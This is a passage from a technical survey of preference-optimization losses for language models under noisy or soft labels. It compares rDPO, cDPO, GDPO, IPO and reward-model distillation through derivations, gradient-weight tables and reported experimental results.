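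$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]L_+ + \big[(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a\big]L_-$$

For this to equal *L*₊ at every value of *h*, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. The only solution is

$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which gives the rDPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

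We can check that it is unbiased by substituting *a* and *b* back into the average. The *L*₋ terms cancel, and the factor on *L*₊ is ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

The two multipliers add up to 1, so this is again the soft-label loss, now with a target of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1 the target is 1.125, which can't be a probability and makes sense only as part of an average. Suppose a pair has an obvious winner and one of its ten labels is flipped. The better answer gets a target of 1.125 from each of the nine correct labels and −0.125 from the flipped one, and the mean is 1.

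The gradient weights at ε = 0.1 are:

| Loss | Target | *h* = −3 | *h* = 0 | *h* = 3 | Very large *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| cDPO | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| rDPO | 1.125 | 1.08 | 0.625 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Exact flip model | none | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 |

At *h* = 3, cDPO narrows the gap and standard DPO barely widens it, while rDPO keeps widening it with more than three times DPO's weight. The differences in weight at *h* = 0 matter less than they appear to. Each loss gives every pair the same weight there, so the first update points in the same direction under all four losses, and the methods separate only as the gaps grow. Optimizers that rescale their updates, such as Adam, also cancel most of the initial difference in size.

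### Why the corrections point in opposite directions

Suppose a share *p* of the population truly prefers the first answer. After random flips, the share of labels in its favour is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that standard DPO then has its optimum at ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), when it should be at ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Flips therefore shrink the gap before anyone smooths a label. cDPO shrinks it a second time, and rDPO reverses the shrinkage:

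| True preference | Flip rate | Correct *h* | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 10% | infinite | 2.20 | 1.52 | infinite |
| 70–30 | 10% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 70–30 | 40% | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

These optima assume that the model averages over many labels for the same pair or for similar pairs. If it sees each pair only once and can memorize it, cDPO looks better. A single label gives no evidence of its own reliability, and cDPO's ceiling of 2.2 limits how firmly the model can learn a wrong label.

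This is a trade-off between bias and variance, and *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) analyses label smoothing in those terms. Reversing one label changes the standard DPO loss on that pair by the size of *h*. cDPO multiplies that change by 1 − 2ε, and rDPO divides it by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 40%, a single wrong label therefore moves the cDPO loss by a fifth as much as the DPO loss, and the rDPO loss by five times as much. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that rDPO follows a flipped label more aggressively than DPO does, but argue that it is still better overall because most labels are correct.

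Random flips also don't change which answer is preferred. As long as ε is below one half, *q* is above one half exactly when *p* is, so with enough data the noisy labels still favour the right answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) measured this in simulations with a linear model and 10–40% random flips. The relative error of the estimated parameters was 0.63 for DPO and 0.41 for rDPO. But the angular error between the estimated and true parameters, which determines how the model ranks answers, was 0.383 for both. In that setting, rDPO improved the estimated size of the preferences but not their direction. Size still matters for a language model because it determines how far the model moves from its reference. Lowering β also lets the model move further, so it may provide some of rDPO's benefit.

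### What the guarantee requires

An unbiased loss doesn't guarantee a good model. For that, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned parameters fall from the optimal ones. With *d* parameters and *n* pairs, the error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The bound also has a constant that grows exponentially with the largest gap the model can express and is about 150 if *h* can reach 5.

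The theory assumes that the flip rate is known. Overestimating it is risky, because rDPO then treats real disagreement as error. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer, every label records the annotator's true preference, and the developer sets ε = 0.1. rDPO then treats all the disagreement as flips and pushes the gap towards infinity, although the correct gap is 2.2. Overestimation also hurt rDPO in simulations by Luo and colleagues. With no flips in the data, rDPO with a positive assumed rate had a relative error of 0.45, compared with 0.16 for DPO.

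Flips must also be independent of what the answers contain. When Luo and colleagues tied them to a feature unrelated to the true preference, DPO learned the wrong direction, and rDPO did no better (its angular error was 0.592, and DPO's was 0.591). *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticizes both methods for applying a uniform correction. A global rate can't correct the errors of an annotator who regularly prefers the longer answer.

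The other conditions concern the model. The strongest result covers log-linear policies, in which only the final layer learns, on top of fixed features. For a neural network in which every layer trains, the bound contains a term that more data can't eliminate. The reference model's answers must also vary in every direction that the features can represent, because the model can't learn a distinction that never appears in the comparisons. Fine-tuning a large language model on a few tens of thousands of pairs probably meets neither condition well.

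### A loss with no lower limit

Unlike the standard DPO loss, which can't fall below zero, the rDPO loss on a pair with a single label has no lower bound. As *h* grows, the first part of the loss goes to zero, and the second part, ε log σ(−*h*)/(1 − 2ε), falls roughly in a straight line. At ε = 0.1, the loss is −0.33 at *h* = 3, −1.25 at *h* = 10 and −12.5 at *h* = 100.

More labels per pair can remove the problem. If a share *q* of them favours the first answer, the average target under rDPO is

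$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This value lies between 0 and 1 only if each answer gets at least a share ε of the labels. At ε = 0.1, if a pair has ten labels, at least one must disagree with the rest, or the loss again has no lower bound. If each pair has only one label, the disagreement has to come from the labels on similar pairs.

A model flexible enough to treat each pair separately can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by fitting every label, including the wrong ones. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't rule this out, because it holds *h* fixed and averages over possible flips, whereas training chooses *h* after the flips have happened. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorems by assuming bounded parameters. In practice, small learning rates and early stopping have to prevent it.

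The problem gets worse at high flip rates. At ε = 0.4 the rDPO gradient weight lies between 2 and 3 for every value of *h*, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has at least two thirds the weight of one it gets badly wrong. This weighting is close to the unweighted version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a language model degenerate.

The exact flip model avoids this. Its loss never falls below −log(1 − ε), or 0.11 at ε = 0.1, and its gradient weight approaches zero for large gaps in either direction. A biased loss can still have its minimum in the right place, and with many labels this one has the same optimum as rDPO, although Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because it is biased. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, it did slightly better than rDPO, with a relative error of 0.385 compared with 0.406. However, it gives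 little weight to any label that strongly contradicts the model, so a model that starts out confidently wrong will be slow to change.

### The IMDb experiment and later tests

In their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 large, a small model even then, to continue the first 20 tokens of an IMDb film review in a positive tone. They first fine-tuned it on IMDb reviews, then generated four continuations for each opening and formed six pairs from them. A sentiment classifier's score served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 12,000, and used 10,000 of them for training. They then flipped each label with a probability of 40% and trained for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step.

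| Method | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

rDPO matched the model trained on clean labels and had already reached 0.99 after 200 steps. Standard DPO was at 0.93 by then, fell to 0.72 at 400 steps and partly recovered.

The task suits rDPO unusually well. The researchers created the flips, so the label noise matches rDPO's assumption exactly. The classifier picks a definite winner in every remaining pair, so the correct gap is infinite and a method that keeps widening it does no harm. A more positive output is also always better, because no other quality matters here. A model that has to write accurate and useful answers can fail in more ways.

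The researchers also trained separate reward models on the noisy labels and used them for reinforcement learning with PPO. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary reward-model loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. Smoothing therefore helped PPO, although it hurt DPO on the same task. As with the clamped labels in *Constitutional AI*, smoothing may have made the reward model less confident and so harder for PPO to exploit, but the experiment didn't test this.

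Two 2026 papers included both methods as baselines for new techniques. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general data set of AI-rated answers, and flipped up to 30% of the labels. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers on 2,000 prompts with those of standard DPO trained on clean labels, so 50% means that the noise did no damage:

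| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

The ranking is the same as on IMDb, but at a flip rate of 30%, rDPO recovers less than half of the lost performance, even when given the correct rate. These results are after two passes over the data. After one pass, the three methods were nearly level, with win rates between 29.3% and 30.4%. This is expected from the gradient weights, because the losses differ only in scale while the gaps are small, and the gaps grow slowly with β = 0.01.

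Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with cDPO and rDPO to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-5.1 compare the summaries with standard DPO's on 800 prompts. With 20% of labels flipped, cDPO won 14% of the comparisons, lost 36%, and tied the rest, while rDPO won 45% and lost 13%. With 40% flipped, cDPO won 11% and lost 26%, while rDPO won 52% and lost 11%.

On this evidence, cDPO with a global rate is a poor remedy for random flips, and rDPO is a partial one. The tests all use artificial flips, though, and they say little about the mistakes that annotators actually make. (In the dialogue tests, where Ray Chowdhury and colleagues added no flips, rDPO also came out ahead.)

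### How much noise standard losses tolerate

If random flips rarely reverse the order of two answers, a developer may not need a correction. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, work out when models trained with standard losses, including DPO, still learn the right order. Most earlier theory studies training that has converged, but Im and Li analyse a limited number of steps, which is closer to how developers fine-tune language models.

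Their theory reduces the task to choosing between two single-token answers. Each prompt becomes a vector of *d* numbers inside the model. Prompts for which the first answer is right cluster around one direction, and prompts for which the second is right cluster around another. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are. Flips then blur the boundary that the model learns between them. Im and Li prove that if the clusters are far enough apart and the number of pairs *N* is large enough, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays below

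$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant *c*, provided that the flip rate is below one half by a margin of the order of

$$\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

With tight clusters and plenty of data, accuracy hardly changes until the flip rate nears 50%. With loose clusters or few pairs, it starts to fall much earlier. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound depends on the flip rate in the same way, so rDPO's theoretical guarantee does not remove the need for more data. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the error rises almost linearly to one half, which is chance.

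Im and Li checked the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express particular attitudes. The model separated the two sides well for "willingness to make acausal trades" and less well for "desire to remove safety precautions". As they flipped more labels, accuracy held up longer on the first set. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated less. Robustness to flipped labels therefore depends partly on the model, so labels that are good enough for one model can be too noisy for another.

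Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware method only if the separation is poor. That seems sensible for random errors, but the theory is about whether the model ranks two given answers correctly and doesn't cover the quality of the text it writes. They leave the analysis of noise-corrected losses to future work.

### Choosing the rate

Published advice on the flip rate varies. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20–40%, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes 5–20% as enough for most annotation. Part of the difference probably arises because the higher range counts ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones.

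Disagreement between annotators gives only an upper limit on the flip rate. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's annotators would imply a flip rate of about 16% if every disagreement came from a mistake, and less if some disagreements reflect taste. To choose the rate, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's dialogue data. The best accuracy on held-out pairs came from 0.1, although those pairs have noisy labels too.

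Software makes it easy to confuse the two methods. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes a single setting, `label_smoothing`, that controls both cDPO and rDPO. Raising it makes the model more cautious under cDPO and more aggressive under rDPO. The library's development version now describes the setting for rDPO as the probability that a label is flipped. The *DPO Trainer* page gives 0.1 as a typical value, but the default is 0, so developers get no correction unless they change it.

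Huang and colleagues offer a more principled way to choose the rate for cDPO. They ask which amount of smoothing, α, brings the gradient from one label closest to the gradient that the true preference share *p* would produce. If closeness means the smallest average squared error, the answer is

$$\alpha = 2p(1-p)$$

which is 0.18 for a 90–10 preference and 0.42 for a 70–30 one. If it means the best chance of getting the gradient exactly right, the answer is the minority's share, 0.1 or 0.3, because a label that agrees with the majority then has a target of exactly *p*. In small logistic-regression tests with little data for the number of parameters, the minority's share gave a lower average test loss than either the squared-error rule or no smoothing. That supports the variance argument for cDPO, at least when the true shares are known.

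They usually aren't, so Huang and colleagues estimate them from groups of pairs. Their method, confidence-aware label smoothing, works as follows:

1. Group the pairs by how confident the model is in whichever answer it prefers.
2. Within each group, count how often the recorded label contradicts the model.
3. Use that fraction as the smoothing rate for the group, blended with a starting value so that a few early pairs don't dominate, and keep it below 0.5.
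4. Update the counts after every batch.

Suppose the starting rate is 0.1 and is given the weight of 100 pairs. If the labels have contradicted the model on 60 of the first 400 pairs in a group, that group's rate becomes (10 + 60)/(100 + 400) = 0.14. The method replaces the single global rate with a few group rates, and it needs no extra computation by the language model because training already produces the probabilities.

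Even an ideal rate doesn't remove cDPO's bias. Huang and colleagues show that the model settles at a probability of 0.82 when the true share is 0.9, and at 0.58 when it is 0.7. Shrinking the preference twice gives these values. The counts also become less informative after the first pass through the data, since a model's predictions rarely contradict labels it has memorized.

In tests on Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B, the adaptive method won more comparisons than it lost against DPO with a fixed smoothing rate, whether GPT-4 or a separate reward model was the judge. Changing the starting value made little difference, which helps when the flip rate is unknown. But the method smooths a label that contradicts the model by the same amount whether the label is a mistake or a legitimate minority view.

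## A separate soft target for each pair

A single smoothing rate treats an obvious choice and a close one alike. If each pair has its own soft label, such as a vote share or a judge's probability, training can use it in two ways. cDPO trains the model to reproduce the label. GDPO, a method from 2024, always trains the model towards the preferred answer, but less strongly when the label is close to 0.5. The formulas below list the preferred answer first, so the soft label *p* lies between 0.5 and 1.

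### Matching the probability

Per-pair cDPO uses the soft-label loss with each pair's own *p*, so a pair's gradient is zero when its gap *h* equals the log-odds of *p*, which is 0 for a tie. If other pairs have pushed the gap of a pair labelled 0.5 up to 2, that pair has a gradient weight of −0.38, which moves the gap back toward 0.

For two equally good answers, such updates pull the model back toward the reference model's ratio of likelihoods, because the gap measures change from the reference model. If the reference model was ten times as likely to write the first answer, cDPO restores that ratio. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes these updates as unnecessary because they force the two answers to have balanced likelihoods, but that happens only if the reference model was equally likely to write both. The updates can also be useful. If other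 pairs have taught the model that longer answers are better, a long answer and a short one that annotators liked equally are evidence against that lesson, and cDPO uses that evidence.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a more stable alternative to DPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\frac{h}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

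The loss is smallest at *h* = 0.5, where the model's implied probability is 0.62. IPO therefore has a finite optimum even with hard labels, so *C2-DPO* (2025) classes it as a soft-label method with targets of σ(0.5) and σ(−0.5). To use a pair's own label, developers replace the 1 in the numerator with 2*p* − 1, which moves the minimum to *h* = *p* − 0.5.

| Soft label | Best *h*, cDPO | Best *h*, IPO |
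|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.499 |

β rescales both columns, so the pattern matters more than the absolute sizes. A judge that returns 0.999 instead of 0.99 raises cDPO's target by half and leaves IPO's almost unchanged. This makes IPO much less sensitive to overconfident labels, but it also means that IPO can hardly tell a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

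### Shrinking the push from near-ties

GDPO starts from weighted geometric averages, which multiply quantities together after raising each to a power. In place of the probability of the winning answer, it uses a blend of both answers' probabilities, and it does the reverse for the losing answer:

$$\bar\pi(y_w \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)^{p}\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)^{1-p}}{Z_w(x)}, \qquad \bar\pi(y_l \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)^{1-p}\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)^{p}}{Z_l(x)}$$

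*Z*ₗ and its counterpart for the winner are normalizing terms. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$\log\bar\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\bar\pi(y_l \mid x) = (2p-1)\big[\log\pi(y_1 \mid x) - \log\pi(y_2 \mid x)\big] - \log Z_w(x) + \log Z_l(x)$$

The reference model gets the same treatment. If we drop the normalizing terms and put the result into the DPO loss, it becomes

$$L_{\mathrm{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)h\big)$$

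with a gradient weight of (2*p* − 1)[1 − σ((2*p* − 1)*h*)]. At *p* = 1 this is standard DPO, and at *p* = 0.5 the pair has no effect at any gap.

The normalizing terms sum over pairs of possible answers, which makes them impossible to compute. GDPO treats them as constants, a common shortcut in deep reinforcement learning. The normalizing term in the derivation of DPO cancels exactly, but these terms are not guaranteed to cancel, and those for the trained model change as it learns. GDPO is therefore better understood as a rule for scaling *h* than as an exact consequence of averaging.

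For a pair labelled 0.7, the gradient weights are:

| Loss | *h* = −2 | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.85 | *h* = 3 | Best *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO (hard label) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | infinite |
| cDPO | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| GDPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 | infinite |

cDPO and GDPO start with the same weight, 0.2. By *h* = 0.85 cDPO has stopped, while GDPO still has most of its initial push. Under GDPO the minority's 30% slows the majority's victory but doesn't change the outcome, so the method makes no attempt to reproduce a split in the population.

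GDPO gives near-ties less weight than clear pairs only while the gaps are small. At a gap of *h* = 3, a pair labelled 0.7 has a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.05 for a pair labelled 1. The two weights cross at a gap of about 2, because GDPO multiplies *h* by 0.4 for the pair labelled 0.7, so that pair's weight falls more slowly as the gap grows. A long training run could therefore end up learning mainly from the near-ties that GDPO was meant to play down.

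Scaling *h* is equivalent to using a smaller β for that pair, so GDPO needs a larger β overall. The developers tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 on a planning task, and DPO did best at 0.1 and GDPO at 0.3. β also multiplies the gradient, so at β = 0.3 GDPO's initial push is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 for a label of 0.95, 0.06 for 0.7 and 0.015 for 0.55. DPO at β = 0.1 gives every pair 0.05. GDPO therefore puts more weight on clear pairs than DPO does and much less on close ones, which the developers call implicit filtering.

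They also made a geometric version of IPO, called GIPO. Substituting the averages into the hard-label IPO loss would set the best gap at 0.5/(2*p* − 1), which is larger for closer pairs, the opposite of what they wanted. Their published loss instead multiplies the IPO loss by (2*p* − 1)². GIPO is therefore ordinary IPO with a weight on each pair, which is 0.81 for a label of 0.95 and 0.16 for a label of 0.7.

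The paper's theoretical guarantee for GDPO is of limited value because it assumes that the gap GDPO learns is 2*p* − 1 times the gap DPO learns. With equal β, this is roughly true in the first steps, when gaps grow in proportion to the gradient weights. But if both methods train until they reach the same loss on a pair, GDPO's gap must be larger than DPO's by a factor of 1/(2*p* − 1).

### Does a better fit produce better text?

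GDPO's developers argue for it over cDPO because of what they call an objective mismatch. cDPO trains the model to predict how people choose between two given answers, but a deployed model has to write one answer, often by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. A model that predicts preferences well can still have a poor answer as its most likely output.

Suppose the reference model writes a weak answer 80% of the time and a better one 20% of the time, and 70% of people prefer the better one. With β = 1, cDPO multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7/3, which raises its probability to 37%. The model matches the population's preference exactly, but its most likely answer is still the weak one.

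The developers illustrated the same effect with a bandit problem, a decision task with 100 possible actions and a reward that changes linearly across them. They drew 500,000 training examples from a distribution with two peaks, near actions 20 and 70, and labelled pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. They fitted the rewards with each loss and computed the resulting policy as the data distribution times $e^{r}$. cDPO fitted the data accurately, but its most likely action was in a low-reward region. DPO and GDPO moved probability to high-reward actions.

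This is weaker evidence against cDPO than it seems. The formula for the policy fixes β at 1, and if the rewards are accurate, it gives the best policy under that penalty. DPO and GDPO look better because they exaggerate the rewards, which has much the same effect as weakening the penalty. (DPO's hard labels presumably always marked the action with the higher reward, because with random votes as labels, DPO would have the same optimum as cDPO.) Developers can also weaken the penalty directly by lowering β. In the two-answer example, lowering it to 0.5 raises the better answer's probability to 58%, with the same soft label and loss.

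However, the argument is right in general that neither a low loss nor accurate predictions of preferences can replace a test of what the model writes. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots the DPO loss against the win rate for many randomly drawn models that choose among three answers. Some of these models have a lower loss than others but also a lower win rate.

### The planning experiments

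The largest differences between the methods come from Plasma Plan, the set of everyday goals and step-by-step plans that GDPO's developers labelled with PaLM 2 Large. They trained PaLM 2 XS, a small model, and had PaLM 2 Large judge its plans for 861 goals against plans that PaLM 2 Large had written itself. They repeated the test on Google's open Gemma models. The table shows how often each trained model won:

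| Model and training data | Before | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, all pairs | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| PaLM 2 XS, no labels of 0.8 or above | 47.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| PaLM 2 XS, more low-confidence pairs | 47.7% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |
| Gemma 2B, all pairs | 35.9% | 57.1% | 50.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 7B, all pairs | 42.6% | 79.6% | 74.3% | 82.6% |

The order is the same in every row. cDPO's deficit is largest when the data contain no confident labels, as we would expect from its smaller target gaps. Against plans by GPT-4, the deficit is even larger, with win rates of 66.2% for DPO, 35.7% for cDPO and 72.4% for GDPO. The IPO family did much worse on this task, at 56.2% for IPO, 55.2% for IPO with soft targets and 58.7% for GIPO.

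The developers also used each trained model as a classifier and checked whether its implied preferences matched the judge's. All three methods did well on pairs that resembled the training data, with one plan by a person and one by PaLM 2 Large. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% when a GPT-4 plan replaced the human one, and to 66.3% when a GPT-3.5 plan did. GDPO was less affected. cDPO had the best average accuracy but wrote the least popular plans, as the mismatch argument predicts. During training, DPO's reward gap grew fastest, while GDPO's grew more moderately.

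The loss function alone may not explain these results. The published search over β covers DPO and GDPO, while cDPO kept DPO's value of 0.1. On Reddit summaries, where all three methods used β = 0.5, cDPO scored about the same as DPO (17.2% and 16.9%) and GDPO reached 19.3%. A plan counts as a win if the judge gives it a probability of at least 0.5. Averaging the probabilities instead shrinks GDPO's lead over DPO on all the planning pairs from 2.3 points to 0.9. The developers found the improvements statistically significant, but they trained each model only once, so their test doesn't account for variation between training runs. They also used the same model to supply the labels and judge the results.

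The sample plans suggest length as another explanation. For the goal "accept survey hit", the cDPO model wrote six steps, the DPO model eight and the GDPO model eleven, ending with "close the survey session". For collecting dirty laundry, the counts were three, six and seven. The judge's criteria included completeness and informativeness, and the win rates don't adjust for length. Two examples prove little, but a length-controlled comparison would have been worth running.

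GDPO's advantage over DPO also doesn't appear to come from resistance to wrong labels. When the developers flipped 30% of the labels, GDPO fell by 4.4 points and DPO by 3.6, although GDPO remained ahead.

These results date from 2024, and the Gemma repeats come from the same paper, so they aren't an independent replication. Probability matching did better in a later test. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models at NVIDIA with a target of σ(ηΔ*r*), where Δ*r* is the difference between a reward model's scores and η is a tunable scale. Apart from a constant, the resulting loss is the per-pair cDPO loss. On held-out chat prompts, its win rate was 1.4 points below that of hard-label DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is within the margin of error, and 3.0 points below for the 70-billion-parameter model. These gaps are much smaller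 than the one on Plasma Plan, perhaps because the researchers tuned each method separately.

Whether soft labels help may depend on what is wrong with the data. *ADPO* (2025) compared hard and soft labels in 12 synthetic scenarios. Hard labels did better in two of the three scenarios with heavy random noise, while soft labels did better in two of the three in which the data distribution shifted. Overall, hard labels did better in seven scenarios and soft labels in five, which is too close to show that either is generally better.

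GDPO's treatment of near-ties is also open to question. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues the opposite, that close pairs are useful if the training suits them. Its method beat all the baselines it tested by about 6 points in win rate on Llama 3 8B. A good model may still have to learn small differences in quality, and GDPO can't distinguish pairs with such differences from pairs whose answers are interchangeable.

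### Reward-model distillation

Instead of turning a reward model's scores into a probability, developers can train the language model to match the difference between the scores. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proposed this as a remedy for DPO's infinite optimum. They first train a reward model on the preference data and score every answer once. They then minimize

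$$L_{\mathrm{distill}} = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - h\big)^2$$

If the scores are 3.2 and 1.7, the target gap is 1.5. The loss is 1 whether *h* is 0.5 or 2.5, so training lowers *h* once it exceeds the target. The loss uses no human labels, so developers can add as many unlabelled pairs as they like. The reward model can also be much larger than the language model, because users never run it.

Fisch and colleagues show that a model that minimizes the DPO loss can not only give rejected answers zero probability but also put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. Suppose every answer appears in only one pair and the model can set each answer's probability freely. Then any model that gives every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer some probability, however small, minimizes the loss.

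They show how this can happen with a model that picks each word independently. If the chosen answer is "the film was good" and the rejected one is "the film was bad", DPO raises the probability of "good" and lowers that of "bad". As "good" becomes more likely, "the", "film" and "was" become less likely, and eventually the chosen sentence does too. The probability shifts towards "good good good good". The effect is strongest when the two answers are nearly identical, which is also when the preference is often least informative. Real language models take word order into account, so this example only illustrates the mechanism.

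Distillation removes the infinite target, because any reward model gives finite scores. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with data covering every possible answer, distillation reaches the same optimum as RLHF with that reward model, and their proof doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. The protection is weaker in practice. A reward model trained on hard labels can overfit and produce very large score differences, although developers can regularize it or stop its training early. On a finite set of pairs, the loss also still depends only on *h*, so both answers can become less likely together.

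### Several reward models and a cautious choice

A language model that copies a bad reward model will be bad too. Fisch and colleagues therefore also propose a pessimistic version, which uses a set of plausible reward models and looks for the language model whose worst-case improvement over the reference model is largest. The loss they minimize is

$$L = \min_i L_{\mathrm{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

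The minimum selects the reward model that the language model already matches best, which would be lenient on its own. The KL term makes the method cautious. Each reward model has its own ideal language model, and Fisch and colleagues prove that the pessimistic choice is the one closest to the reference model in this KL divergence. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It averages over answers that the reference model would write, so it becomes very large if the trained model almost stops producing them, which also discourages the collapse that plain distillation permits.

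A set that is too small may contain no good reward model, but if the set is too large, almost any change to the language model will score worse under some member, so training will barely change it.

To test robustness, the researchers trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel all the pairs. The oracle's labels favored the longer summary in 61% of pairs with clearly different lengths. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, trained PaLM 2 XS on each, and scored its summaries with the oracle.

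When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO. The best method was usually a pessimistic ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best. Adding the KL term to ordinary DPO gave no advantage over distillation, so the reward model seems to matter more than the KL term.

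The ensemble worked largely because the researchers knew which bias to look for. When the training data favoured short summaries, the language model tended to match reward models that favoured long ones. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model didn't help. A developer who doesn't know how the data are biased would find it harder to build a useful ensemble.

Without an artificial bias, the gains over DPO were small or absent. On Anthropic's Helpful dialogues, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the ensemble won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

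### A probability or a reward difference

For one pair, the two targets agree. A reward difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82, and both losses are smallest at *h* = 1.5. The losses differ in how their gradients change away from that minimum. Suppose the reward model gives a difference of 10 and the language model has *h* = 8. The squared loss has the same gradient as it would for a target of 2 and *h* = 0. The gradient of the probability loss has a magnitude of only 0.0003, because differences of 8 and 10 both correspond to probabilities very close to 1.

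Sun and colleagues compared the targets directly. They used one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, both to label the training data and to judge the results, so the labels were correct by definition. With two answers per prompt, their squared loss is the same as distillation. The table shows win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts:

| Training target | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
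| Hard label (DPO) | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Probability | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Reward difference | 63.3% | 72.1% |

The probability target also did better when the models generated new answers during training. At 70 billion parameters, its win rate was 85.7%, against 78.5% for the squared version, whose training became unstable partway through. The squared version probably did worse because large reward differences dominate its loss, even though matching them exactly hardly changes which answer the model prefers. This is consistent with the results on biased summaries, where the reward model helped to correct misleading labels. That experiment didn't include a probability target set by the same reward model, so the benefit may not depend on the squared loss.

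Reward differences do contain more information when they are accurate. At a true gap of 5, about one vote in 149 goes to the worse answer, and at a gap of 6, about one in 404. Distinguishing these gaps by votes takes hundreds of annotators, while a single precise rating would be enough. The known guarantees for methods that learn only from rankings require a number of pairs that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that with accurate ratings, the number grows only polynomially.

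One of their methods adds the two kinds of evidence together:

$$L = -\log\sigma(h) + \frac{(\Delta\hat r - h)^2}{2V}$$

Δ*r̂* is the difference between the ratings, and *V* is the assumed variance of its errors. The loss behaves like distillation when *V* is small and like DPO when *V* is large. The second term can be omitted for pairs without ratings, and the method still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

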